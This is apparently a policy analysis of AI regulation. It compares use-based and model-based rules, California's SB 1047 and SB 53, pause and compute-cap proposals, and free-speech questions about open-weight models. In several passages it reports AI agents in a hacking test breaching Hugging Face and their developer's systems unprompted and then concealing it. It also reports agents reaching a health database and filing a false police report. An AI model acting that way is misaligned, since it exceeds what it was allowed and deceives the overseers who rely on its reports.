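EFF's principle of use-based regulation would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. The best argument for it is that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts outside the model. In a letter about SB 1047 of 26 March 2024, EFF (2024) borrowed an example from Narayanan and Kapoor. A phishing email may contain only a mention of an urgent deadline and a request to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer can therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

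EFF's Guariglia made a related point to Congress in June 2026. He contrasted a general-purpose model that compiles everything available about citizens, which he called a significant threat to privacy, with specialised models that look for weaknesses in infrastructure or make a website easier for blind people to use. He also said that a model at the frontier today will probably fall behind it within a couple of months, and that models behind the frontier are remarkably capable. A rule about a particular use applies to a model whether or not it is at the frontier. A fixed compute threshold partly addresses the problem of models falling behind, since it still covers a model after newer ones overtake it, but it doesn't cover capable models trained with less compute than the threshold.

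Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* takes a middle position, arguing that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, should have regulated AI systems instead of the models inside them. It uses the analogy of policymakers in 1984 worrying about harmful uses of computer chips.

The case for model-based regulation is strongest where the user does not intend to obey the law. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, and another rule about AI will not stop someone prepared to commit it. The developer may be the last party in the chain who will comply, and is best placed to test the model before release. The Assembly committee said that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can also combine that information and guide the person through making one. The committee also worried that, if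 many services depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt health care and finance at the same time. A legislature that regulated each use separately would have to find the same flaw in each one.

These arguments mostly concern different harms. A developer can't see the circumstances that determine whether an email is part of a fraud, but it can test whether a model gives working instructions for a pandemic pathogen, which are dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. It is therefore consistent to want rules on how models are used to address fraud, and rules on the models themselves to address pandemic pathogens.

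### Damage before there is a product

The Hugging Face breach is a difficult case for both approaches. It happened during an internal test and involved no customer or product, so a law about AI in hiring, policing or welfare would not have covered it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

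EFF's principle can stretch to cover the case, with OpenAI as the user and testing a model's hacking ability as the use. A legislature could regulate that use, for instance by requiring developers to keep such tests off networks that connect to the internet. But it would have to define which tests are risky enough to need the rule. That would depend largely on what the model can do, so even a use-based law would contain a judgment about models.

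One might expect SB 53 to do better, since it covers models that a developer uses only internally. It does reach the risk. Large developers have to explain how they manage the danger that a model used internally will get around oversight. The incident itself fits the law's definitions poorly, even if the models were above 10²⁶. A critical safety incident under SB 53 means one of four things:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation, if death or injury results
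- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

No one was reported hurt, and the known damage was far below a catastrophe, so the remaining question is whether the deception clause applies. A prosecutor could argue that it does, because the agents tried to cover up what they had done and the evaluation was about hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the episode did not materially raise the risk of mass casualties. The committee records that late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 was broader. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm when a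 model acted without a user's request or when technical controls failed critically. The breach would more plausibly fall under that wording.

EFF's more recent work points to a third approach, regulating how a developer runs its systems. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that legislators were right to be concerned about the breaches at AI companies and urged them to base cybersecurity rules on best practices. McKinney and Python (2026) added in November, in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, that the relevant security practices have existed for a long time. OpenAI itself wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

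The advantages of a duty of this kind are that it applies to small laboratories as well as large ones and can be justified without estimating the chance of extinction. It is less certain how much it would achieve. AI as Normal Technology holds that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. Best practice can only require what people already know how to do, while those who fear catastrophe worry mainly about systems that nobody knows how to control.

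### EFF's letter and the veto of SB 1047

EFF's position on SB 1047 in the March 2024 letter was "support if amended". That label is misleading on its own, because the amendment EFF wanted would have removed most of the rules for developers and focused the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster.

EFF wrote that asking developers to assess the harm their systems could do is good practice and should be standard. Its first complaint was about the draft bill's definitions. Reportable incidents included a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the bill defined neither a sustained sequence nor unsafe behaviour. The bill also listed several dangerous capabilities and then added other threats of comparable severity. EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, by what metric and with whose input.

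EFF's second complaint was about criminal penalties. Under the draft, a developer could determine that its model was safe but faced these penalties if it was wrong. EFF considered this a harsh punishment for failing to predict the future. A 30-day grace period for honest mistakes did not satisfy EFF, since problems might take longer to appear and developers can't control what people do with a model after release. EFF also warned in the letter that only the richest companies could work out how to comply, that focusing on distant catastrophes distracts from present harms, and that the rules for identifying cloud customers and shutting down models were unclear.

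By June the bill no longer contained the phrase about unsafe behaviour, and an incident had to increase the risk of specified harms, but the clause on other harms of comparable severity stayed. The committee's amendments removed the self-certified exemption, which would have required a developer to decide that a model was harmless before training it. The Chamber of Commerce had called that a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that does not exist. Developers would still have certified their own compliance under penalty of perjury, and outside audits would not have been compulsory until 2028. Perjury normally requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest prediction that turned out wrong would not have been a crime under that provision, though a cautious lawyer might still have told a small developer not to sign.

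EFF's point about cost looks weaker when applied to the June text, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, because a company that can afford such a training run can also afford lawyers. The committee relied on that threshold when it insisted that the requirements were not onerous. The threshold does not resolve the coalition's worry that developers near it would have to prove they were under it.

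Senator Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August after discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In its October review of the legislative session, EFF (2024) said it had opposed the bill but supported parts of it, such as CalCompute. It said the version that passed still had confusing rules and a "shaky self-certification mechanism". EFF counted the bill's defeat among the year's victories and asked lawmakers to consider regulation that focuses on real-world harms.

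The free-market coalition came to a similar conclusion but had different priorities. Like EFF, it thought the bill demanded guarantees that no developer could give and exposed developers to liability for things beyond their control. It called the exemption a form of the precautionary principle, which requires an activity to be shown safe before it may proceed. But R Street and the other signatories also worried that start-ups would leave California and take tax revenue with them, and that the law would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. They wanted the bill substantially changed or withdrawn. EFF wanted the state to fund public computing properly and to build in protection against industry capture, which isn't a free-market request. The overlap between the letters shows that the bill had drafting problems, but not that the two camps wanted the same law.

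Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces at length, draws on both approaches. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. On his account the threshold catches both too little and too much, which is possible because it is a proxy for risk. Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and did not rule out a California-only law, but he wanted it to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

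A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. SB 53's strictest duties apply to fewer developers, so if his only objection had been to which models the law covered, he should have objected to it more. But SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 30% of the cost of training for a repeat offence. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. An imprecise threshold does less damage when it triggers disclosure than when it can block a model's release, so objections to a compute threshold are best judged together with the duty it triggers.

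### Which harms count

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
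- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition has no clause for other harms of comparable severity, so it avoids the vagueness that EFF had criticised in the earlier bill. An early draft of SB 1047 counted only harms that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee noticed that this might have excluded stabbings by a robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The replacement excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible, but that could include information from another AI model. SB 53 closes this gap by excluding such harm only if the information is available from a comparable public source other than a foundation model,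 the category of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

It also excludes falls in share prices and the lawful activity of the federal government. The second exclusion matters to groups such as EFF, which told Congress that its opposition to mass government surveillance with generative AI is the baseline for all its other recommendations. Surveillance is not among the three kinds of conduct in any case.

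SB 53 does not cover discrimination. Suppose an AI system wrongly refused benefits to 300,000 people and each lost $5,000. The total loss would be $1.5 billion, which is above the law's $1 billion threshold. But the law would not apply, because a wrongful refusal does not involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a listed crime or an escape from control, and the losses would probably not count as a single incident. A developer could therefore publish everything SB 53 requires without mentioning this risk. The law concentrates on less established dangers, even though the Assembly committee acknowledged that bias, privacy violations and deepfakes had already done harm, while loss of control was less established and still debated.

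The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also centres on a short list of risks. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider broader types of risk, including discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, when looking for further systemic risks, but they have more room to conclude that none of these is systemic.

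The argument against making rights harms optional or leaving them out is that developers test for the harms the law names, and outsiders learn what those tests reveal. If the law omits a harm, there is less evidence of it, and a later legislature may take that as a sign that the harm is small. AlgorithmWatch's objection to counting deaths more readily than injuries to dignity or justice also applies to SB 53, which defines catastrophe entirely by casualties and dollars.

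Defenders of a short list of harms have a good answer, part of which comes from those who favor regulating how AI is used. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends on the employer, the applicants and how the employer uses the model's output. A developer testing the model before release knows none of these, so a rule for employers would work better. Newsom's expert group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond that already posed by earlier technology such as search engines. A narrow definition is also easier to enforce and harder to stretch, which civil-liberties lawyers usually want from a law with penalties. But this answer holds only if the state also regulates automated decisions, because a frontier law with a short list would not address harms such as hiring discrimination.

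Several rights groups were willing to accept the short list. Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group that had taken the same "support if amended" position as EFF on SB 1047, is listed as a supporter of SB 53. So are the Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and TechEquity Action. TechEquity Action's support is notable because TechEquity's principles for AI concern people's access to work, housing and health care. The committee cautioned that some organisations might not have had time to revise their positions after the final amendments, and supporting a bill does not mean approving of every omission in it. EFF is listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

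### What CDT told California

CDT took a different position in April 2025, when it commented on the draft report of Newsom's expert group. The final version of that report shaped SB 53. CDT did not ask the group to recommend regulating uses instead of models. It praised the draft for relying on evidence and for seeking more, and argued that without government action the evidence for good policy would arrive too slowly. This position avoids much of the dispute over speculation, because legislators who do not know how dangerous frontier models are can require developers to disclose information that would help them find out.

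CDT thought voluntary disclosure too unstable for this purpose. Companies assess the same risk in different ways, so outsiders can't compare the results, and a company under commercial pressure can drop its promises. CDT cited a report that Google had broken a commitment to publish reports on significant new models. It expected the temptation to break such commitments to grow, because delaying a release costs more when the model could earn more, and a company may not want to publicize its model's hazardous abilities.

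A vague disclosure duty would not help much either. CDT warned of "transparency-washing", in which a company makes token disclosures that change nothing and use up the political will for better rules. It wanted each requirement to serve a specific regulatory aim and to come with incentives for honest reporting. It also wanted developers to disclose their technical safeguards, how they judge whether those safeguards work, how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, and what they will do if a serious risk materialises. In its comments, CDT gave the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Researchers compete to produce defences with high scores, but a score means little to someone who doesn't know what level of protection the developer considers adequate.

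CDT applied the same reasoning to tests before release. An outside scientist learns almost nothing from an overall risk rating of "low" or "medium". The science of AI assessment is young, and even tests a company runs in good faith can be badly flawed. CDT cited an independent run of a mathematics test whose results differed substantially from those of OpenAI's own run on the same model. It therefore asked for enough detail for experts to criticise and repeat the tests. It welcomed the draft's proposals to protect independent researchers, but said the group had left out third-party assessments before release and should consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access.

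CDT noted that developers increasingly release frequent small updates to existing models. No single update may justify a new report, but together they can considerably change a model's abilities and risks. A law that takes effect only at major releases would miss these changes, so CDT suggested also requiring reports at regular intervals. It was encouraged that the draft discussed how cost and other measures could complement compute thresholds, and thought the subject needed further investigation. It did not endorse a particular threshold or reject the idea of one, whereas EFF prefers rules about uses.

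CDT also supported adverse event reporting and wanted researchers to have access to data about how people use AI, which it thought companies could share without compromising users' privacy.

CDT's last concern was constitutional. Requiring a company to disclose something compels it to speak, and American courts generally apply their strictest First Amendment test when the government compels someone to deliver a particular message, though some disclosure rules face a gentler test. CDT urged the group to draft its recommendations with that difference in mind. It cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 appeal ruling against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The ruling matters for the list of harms because a requirement to publish the result of a test for help with nerve agents is easier to defend as a demand for facts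 than a requirement to say what a company considers misinformation or bias. A legislature that wants to add harms to people's rights to a frontier law would do better to ask for measurements, such as error rates for different groups of people, than for a company's opinions.

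## Pauses, compute caps and bans on superintelligence

SB 53 lets a developer train any model, as long as it publishes how it manages the risks. After the breaches of summer 2026, AI executives, members of Congress and a group of nonprofits asked for the most advanced work to slow down or stop. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid, for how long, and who would decide.

### What each proposal would forbid

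In a voluntary slowdown, companies agree to develop more capable models more slowly without a legal requirement to do so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The plan includes international coordination of safety standards and outside evaluators with extensive access to the laboratories. Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that EU law may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards, but not coordination that limits output or keeps new companies out.

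A pause can be set by agreement or by law. The best-known call for one, a 2023 open letter quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

A compute cap limits how much computing power goes into a model, while a ban on superintelligence forbids a level of ability, regardless of the computing power needed to reach it. The same draft quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

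| Proposal | What the law forbids | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary slowdown | Nothing | The companies | When companies withdraw |
| Pause | Developing more capable models, if the pause is a law | The companies or a legislature | On a date, or when a condition is met |
| Compute cap | Training above a set amount of compute | Whoever sets the number | When the law expires or changes |
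| Ban on superintelligence | Building a system above a level of ability | Whoever judges that a system has reached the level | Never, or when a condition is met |

An earlier bill from Sanders, in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would limit the overall supply of computing power rather than target specific training runs.

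EFF has written to Congress against "a broad AI moratorium", meaning a ban on states making AI laws. The letter is not evidence of EFF's view on a pause in AI development.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who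 broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and loss of their charters, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters, and the sponsors have described it in two ways. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, also includes systems that only "match" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the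 summary's wording covers models already on sale, since they match people at a broad range of written tasks. That argument would be harder to make under the press release's wording.

A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. A ban based on a model's abilities therefore raises the same problem that EFF saw in SB 1047's criminal penalties, unless the law punishes only people who knew what they were building.

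Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer acting in a personal capacity. The bill had little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations the day before the announcement that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In late November, Common Dreams reports, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a pause and a ban, while Representative Yassamin Ansari said action could not wait until 2027.

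Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, responded to the bill in an opinion piece for Common Dreams. He argues that developers could spend years disputing what counts as human-level intelligence, whereas a regulator can check whether an agent is able to run code, spend money or reach a protected database. He would tie safeguards to what an agent has permission to do. This is close to EFF's use-based regulation, but Tsipursky presents it as an addition to the debate on superintelligence, which he thinks Congress should also pursue.

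### How the groups responded

On 14 September Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, responded to the executives, saying that their warnings deserved to be heeded but that they should not write the rules. Greer wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected. "Congress should act," Greer said in remarks carried by Common Dreams, "but they shouldn't just do whatever the AI bros tell them to." The statement concerns who should write the rules and leaves their content open, so someone who agrees with it could support a pause, an audit law or a liability law.

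Three days later, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues at EFF responded by urging lawmakers to concentrate on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. In November, EFF's McKinney and Python added that developers had detected most of the year's breaches only long afterwards because they monitored their tests inadequately. These priorities point towards rules for safer testing, but they do not amount to a position for or against a pause.

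The Pro-Human Declaration came from a different kind of coalition. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gathered figures from across American politics in Washington, including Sanders and Steve Bannon. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke there on 15 September. More than a million people have signed the declaration, according to Scripps News, and its principles range from telling people when they are dealing with an AI to keeping AI under meaningful human control. Aguirre wants developers to prove to "someone who can say no", before they build a system, that they can control it. A privacy group could easily accept the principle of telling people about AI and still worry about who would have the power to refuse.

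This report records no position by EFF, the ACLU, EPIC, Access Now or EDRi on the Sanders-Casar bill, the industry's calls for a slowdown or the declaration, though they may have taken positions. It also does not establish whether any of them signed the declaration.

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, proposed isolating frontier AI models, a measure short of a pause. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) describes a body that would set isolation standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models away from outside networks and under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the incidents mainly show engineering mistakes. His view is close to EFF's. Isolation is also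 a sensible remedy for bad engineering, however, so the plan could appeal to people who reject Hinton and Bengio's fears about extinction.

### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze new AI models, a halt that Congress had not enacted. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) calls the plaintiffs online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Public Citizen is a consumer group, so its part in the suit does not show that civil-liberties groups want a freeze.

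The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The plaintiffs say the companies' practices create a public nuisance, which Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* explains as harm to public health and enjoyment. Lawyers have traditionally made public nuisance claims over problems like pollution, where one business injures a whole community. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who represents the plaintiffs, says knowingly developing AI systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance.

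The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' own warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

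The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but weaker evidence of its size, since an executive's 25% estimate is the sort of personal judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The intrusions are firmer evidence, but a judge could respond by ordering the companies to isolate their tests. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need to show that new models would be dangerous even with better security. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that the practice cost them money or property, which is hard to do when the main harm lies in the future.

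The plaintiffs want the court to stop the five companies from developing and releasing new models, Common Dreams reports. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". A judge can hear evidence about control, but it is hard to see how a judge would determine whether the public has had a say. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. We know of no later ruling.

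States have made narrower requests. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. In October eight states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that safety policy should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit names five companies, which partly meets that objection.

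### The case against a cap, tested on five companies

Concerns that civil-liberties groups have raised about other government powers can be combined into an argument against capping compute:

1. A cap makes advanced research depend on permission, which gives power to the officials who grant it and to the large companies best able to obtain it.
2. A government that forbids a computation also forbids people from finding out what it would show.
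3. Powers that governments take in an emergency tend to outlast it.
4. Narrower rules could prevent the same harm.
5. Therefore governments should not cap training compute.

The argument looks strongest against a broad licensing system, so a narrow law is a fairer test. Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP for one year, with no exemptions, and only five companies can afford such runs.

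The fear of official favouritism has a recent basis. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, because of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. In oral testimony to Congress, Guariglia (2026) said that the government had labelled companies a supply-chain risk when they refused to let it use their products for mass surveillance. An official willing to do that could also delay a licence. The narrow cap has no licences and nobody may exceed the limit, so no company gains by pleasing the government, although officials could still investigate selectively. The Sanders-Casar bill is more exposed to this objection, because its pause leads to a permanent system of federal approvals.

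The same feature weakens the worry that regulation favors large companies. Kinský, in *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*, argues that today's leaders can absorb the cost of lawyers, safety departments and audits more easily than smaller rivals, and that Amodei's idea of exemptions from antitrust law could help them shut out cheaper competitors. A flat cap requires no such paperwork from companies far below it, and they could use the year to catch up. But they could not overtake the leaders by training larger models, and the leaders would keep earning money from their existing models. If the law instead named the five companies, a sixth could exceed the cap freely, and the five would probably claim that Congress was punishing them without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

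The narrow cap restricts inquiry only for experiments that five companies can afford, so a university laboratory would notice no difference. It would also prevent some safety research, since nobody could study how models above the limit behave. The Sanders-Casar ban would reach further, because it applies to any person and depends on what a system can do. Casar says it also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Unless the text defines that tightly, the ban could worry an academic who uses one program to improve another.

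American history supports the worry about emergencies. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set the act's section on business records to expire at the end of 2005, but renewed it repeatedly until 2020, and for years the National Security Agency used that section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An expiry date therefore helps only if legislators are willing to let a power lapse. The Sanders-Casar pause ends when a new department finishes its rules, not on a set date, so an administration could prolong it by working slowly.

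A further difficulty is technical. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. To hold ability at the level of the first year, the cap after *t* years would have to be:

cap = 10²⁷ ÷ 2ᵗ FLOP

The cap would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations after three years and to 3.1 × 10²⁵ after five, the latter well below the threshold in California's law. It would then cover many more developers. If Congress left the cap at 10²⁷, the five companies could train a model in the fifth year that would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁸ operations at the start. A narrow cap can therefore delay more capable models for a year or two, but holding them back for longer would mean extending it to more developers. The cap would also require some monitoring of large computing clusters, which would become more intrusive as the limit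 fell.

The fourth premise is the hardest to settle. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the July breach. A cap would have prevented it only if the model involved had been above the limit, and a cap would not stop a company from running a thousand copies of a model it already has. On the evidence of 2026 alone, security rules therefore fit the problem better. The case for a cap depends on the prediction that future models will defeat the security people know how to build, and EFF's point about neglected precautions does not address that prediction.

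### The case for a cap

Supporters say that a few executives are already deciding how much risk everyone else must bear. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises a column in which Sanders cites polling that 91% of Americans want safeguards on AI, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that the technology could threaten human survival. These figures are strong support for regulation in general, but they don't show that people want a cap, since "safeguards" could equally mean audits or a privacy law. A vote in Congress would be a better form of consent than a poll or an order from a single court.

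A cap could also free companies from a race they say they dislike. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei made a similar statement about other countries in February. A company that stops alone loses ground, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. Writing about an industry alliance on AI security, Public Citizen makes the related point that voluntary groups cannot compel anyone to take part or hold anyone accountable for failures. A law binding all five companies would solve that problem within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Without an agreement with China, Hassabis's condition that other countries also pause would remain unmet.

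The narrow cap checks corporate power less than its supporters might hope. It stops the five companies from deciding how large a model to train, but leaves them their existing models, customers and data. It would do little for someone mainly worried about surveillance or unfair decisions. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies with the people who control the technology. Critics who share her view would care less about a year's delay in training than about rules on what companies and governments may do with the models they already have.

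## Open-weight models and freedom of speech

A compute cap would leave a few companies in charge of the models they already have. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can no longer control how they use it. CDT (2024) values publication because it spreads power beyond those few companies. People who fear a catastrophe object that nobody can undo publication. In the United States, the legal question is whether a government may forbid publication, or require developers to test a model and wait for approval first.

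### What a release allows and what it rules out

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. At two bytes per number, the file for a model with 70 billion parameters is about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. People who use a closed model never receive this file. They send their questions to the company's servers, where the company can record them, refuse to answer, alter the model or close an account. Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machines.

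Researchers can look inside an open-weight model and run tests its developer might not allow. Users can ask about an illness or a legal problem without the developer seeing the question, and anyone can train the model further, for example on a language the developer neglected. After the July breach, Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to do the forensic work, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, reports that the analysis took hours instead of days and that none of the company's sensitive data had to leave its systems.

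Once a model's weights are released, neither the company nor a government can take them back, as Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains, and no central log shows who is using the model or for what. A person running the model at home can leave out the filters that check questions and answers on the company's servers, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. By OpenAI's figure, which worried the California committee, 50 to 100 examples can be enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending such models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

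The lack of a log of everyone's questions might make it harder for the police to find a terrorist, but it also keeps millions of other people's worries private.

Open weights are not the same as open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for any purpose. CDT points out that some open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses. A licence that forbids weapons work, for example, deters only people who respect its terms. Developers also often keep the training data to themselves. A person with the weights but not the data can change the model but can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) therefore treat openness as a separate spectrum for each component of an AI system. A statute that gave special treatment only to "open-source" models could leave out many models that people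 can freely download.

### From encryption code to model weights

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a government licence and had to register as an arms dealer before he could legally put an encryption program he had written on the internet. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that the restrictions on publication were unconstitutional. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

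*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the appeal court withdrew its 1999 opinion for a rehearing, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. Two other appeal courts accepted that code can be speech, but this does not guarantee that its publisher will win. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but favoured a less demanding test because the rules were aimed at what the code does. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had since changed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that even object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, can be expressive, but it upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from publishing a program for unlocking DVDs.

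Applied to AI models, the free-speech argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of information, including information in a form that only specialists or machines can use.
2. Someone who publishes model weights publishes information of this kind.
3. A government that requires permission before publication must prove that a serious harm is real and that the requirement would prevent it.
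4. No government has proved this for open-weight models in general.
5. Therefore a government may not require permission to publish them.

Lawyers disagree most about the second step, which treats model weights like source code. The 1999 panel said source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans", but nobody reads a model's billions of parameters. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this ground that weights function mainly as machine-readable instructions, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which advises policymakers on how a licensing law could survive in court, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment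 Problem* also questions whether a model's outputs are one human speaking to another, since ChatGPT may pick Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. The article still allows that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

In 2024, CDT accepted that weights resemble a very complex database more than code and that this might matter to a court. But it argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption software, because they capture the characteristics of a vast amount of human language and imagery. People "read" them with other software and receive essays, pictures or scientific explanations. The Constitution protects the right to receive ideas as well as to express them, so the identity of the speaker may not matter. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, relies on the same right and adds that companies make protected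 editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Another essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of "pure speech" and argues that they deserve the strongest protection.

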